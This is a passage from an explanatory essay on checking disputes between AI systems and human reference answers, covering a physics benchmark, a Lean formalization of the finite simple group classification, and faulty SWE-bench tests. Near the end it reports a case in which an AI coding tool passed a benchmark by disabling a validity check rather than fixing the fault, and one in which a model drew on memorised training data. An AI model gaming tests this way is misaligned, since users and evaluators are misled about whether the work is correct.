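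An "undecidable" option can flag such cases sooner, but reviewers need to say why they chose it. Some may only need to look something up, and in about 80% of the judgements where the fact checkers had said they would have to, they then found evidence for or against the chatbot's text. Others may think that informed people dispute the answer, which is a reason to consider the case itself ambiguous. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators had an option of this kind, with the example of how long the flu virus survives on surfaces, where reliable sources give different answers. Reviewers use such options unevenly, as the panels of radiologists that disagreed about lung nodules did, so a case should count as ambiguous only if two or more people choose the option independently.

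Researchers can then keep the ambiguous cases in the total without awarding them to either side. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, adjudicators backed the AI in 130 of 200 disputes and the humans in 70, giving the AI a lead of 6 percentage points. If 60 of those disputes turned out to be ambiguous, and the adjudicators had given 40 of them to the AI and 20 to the humans, the count would become 90 to 50 and the lead would fall to 4 points.

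## Physics, mathematics and code: disputes that can be checked

If a physicist says that a colleague dropped a minus sign in line 12 of a calculation, anyone who can follow the calculation can check that line. By contrast, when two careful reviewers still disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, a third can only add another opinion. The physicist may have noticed the mistake because an AI pointed to it, and may be inclined to trust that AI, but this doesn't affect whether the sign is right. Anchoring therefore does less damage here, though an answer that reviewers have already seen can still affect which mistakes they look for.

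In the earlier formula for adjudicators' mistakes, a and h are then both close to 1, so the share of disputes the AI appears to win is close to the share it truly wins. Confirming an error settles that the solution is wrong, but a reviewer who finds no error may have missed one. Somebody also has to suspect a mistake before anyone looks for it.

### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 calculations with unpublished answers from experts in theoretical physics. Many were variations on the experts' own recent work. One was a four-dimensional version of a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, and it took an author of the original paper about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46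 with or without web search, and three other systems solved between 21 and 34 with it.

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and a language model deciding whether two formulas match would add mistakes of its own. The researchers avoided those mistakes by supplying a value for each quantity and comparing the resulting numbers.

At first they marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then rechecked these with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer proved right in every case. The paper doesn't give the number of answers involved, but if there were four, the recheck raised Astra's score from 90% to 98%.

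The human raters themselves conceded these disputes, which is more convincing than a ruling by a third party who might have favoured the AI. The problems are also public, so other physicists can repeat the calculations.

The main text describes no similar review of the answers that matched the experts' solutions from the start, so the re-check could only raise Astra's score, as with the chlamydia tests. But an expert and an AI are much less likely to give the same wrong answer when the answer is a number that nobody could guess. Suppose each gets 10% of 1,000 questions wrong, independently of the other. Both are wrong on about 10. If the questions are yes/no, their wrong answers match on all 10, and reviewers see no disputes. If the answers are long decimals, their wrong answers almost always differ, so reviewers see nearly all 10 as disputes.

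The expert and the AI can still agree on a wrong number if they make the same mistake, for example by copying a faulty formula from the same paper. Several models can also make the same mistake, as on the black-hole problem, where three of the systems working without web search calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an expert's solution could contain the same mistake as a model's answer.

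Redoing a calculation doesn't settle a dispute about what the question means. After the final runs, the researchers found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and they accepted either reading. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No system solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem's solution plays on the wording of the question.

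### An audit of a 15,000-page proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of these building blocks was complete, in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages.

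Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company rewrote this proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and conditions that an author had left out. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a technical result that the whole classification depends on. The theorem is true, but *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples.

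A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), identifies the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. The flaw had been in the literature for 40 years. Axiom then worked with two group theorists, Lyons and Solomon, and closed the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a specialist can check it without knowing how it was found.

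Unlike most of the audits so far, the project exposed this error without anyone first disputing the proof. Lean rejects an argument with a missing step, so the agents had to justify every step they used, including those that all earlier readers had accepted. But they could miss errors in any part of the published proof that they bypassed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the code follows the original proof but takes a different route to the unbalanced group theorem.

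### What a proof checker leaves to people

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. People still have to judge whether the written statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

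That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A formal statement that is weaker than readers assume is worse, because it can still be proved. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, of which 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper.

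The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, and considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the statement "every finite simple group is on this list" would be false and so could not be proved.

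This reasoning doesn't cover a definition that is too broad. If the code for one family accidentally included extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable. Ruling this out means reading the definitions, but they take up only 5,600 lines, about one in every 7,700 of the full code.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra checks for code that might mislead, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. For high-stakes cases, a person writes the statement in a separate trusted file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. The remaining risks include a mistake in the trusted file and a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks each step. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof.

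Confirming a proof can also take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine quickly ran out of memory. The author made no claims about the result until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Tests that reject working code

Programmers check code by running tests on it, and benchmarks for coding models use tests as the reference standard. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on past problems in open-source projects. A model reads the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

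By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the fault lay with the models or the benchmark. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team verified every problem they reported. The published percentages imply these counts:

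| Engineers' verdict | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the description doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra features the description doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

In one task, the tests load a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the original programmer fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Anyone can confirm either mismatch by comparing the description with the tests.

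The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, even though OpenAI paid engineers to screen the tasks in 2024 and three of them reviewed each candidate task.

### Wrong fixes that pass

OpenAI's audit started from o3's failures, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict, which make correct fixes fail. Tests that are too lax let wrong fixes pass, so the task looks solved. The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

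OpenAI did examine some passes for another reason. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter appeared in a later version of the software, so it had evidently seen this information in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason.

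Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked fixes from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed. They then had a language model write new tests designed to distinguish each tool's fix from the human one, and 29.6% of the passing fixes behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing fixes were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about 6 points.

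In one case, a geometry program failed to create a point with ordinary coordinates in one mode because it wrongly detected imaginary numbers. The human programmer corrected the detection. The AI tool switched off the check in that mode, which stopped the error and passed the benchmark's tests. A new test creates a point that does have an imaginary coordinate, which the human version rejects and the AI version accepts. Anyone can run the test to confirm this.

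A test can show that two programs behave differently, but people still have to decide which behaviour is right. In 55 of the 77 cases, Wang and colleagues could not say for certain that the AI's fix was wrong, partly because the descriptions didn't always specify what the program should do.

The two kinds of fault push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks and fails all 82 faulty ones. Dropping those 82 raises its score from 80% to 95.7% (400 of 418), which is the score an audit of failures alone would give. If 11% of its passes were also wrong, its true score would be 85.2% (356 of 418). The 11% comes from older tools and may not hold for current models.

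A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also looked for lax tests. It covers SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgement before seeing the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in a parallel review by AI agents supervised by a researcher.

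The two reviews differed most over lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If they checked a random 100 of those and found no faults, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the 445 were broken.
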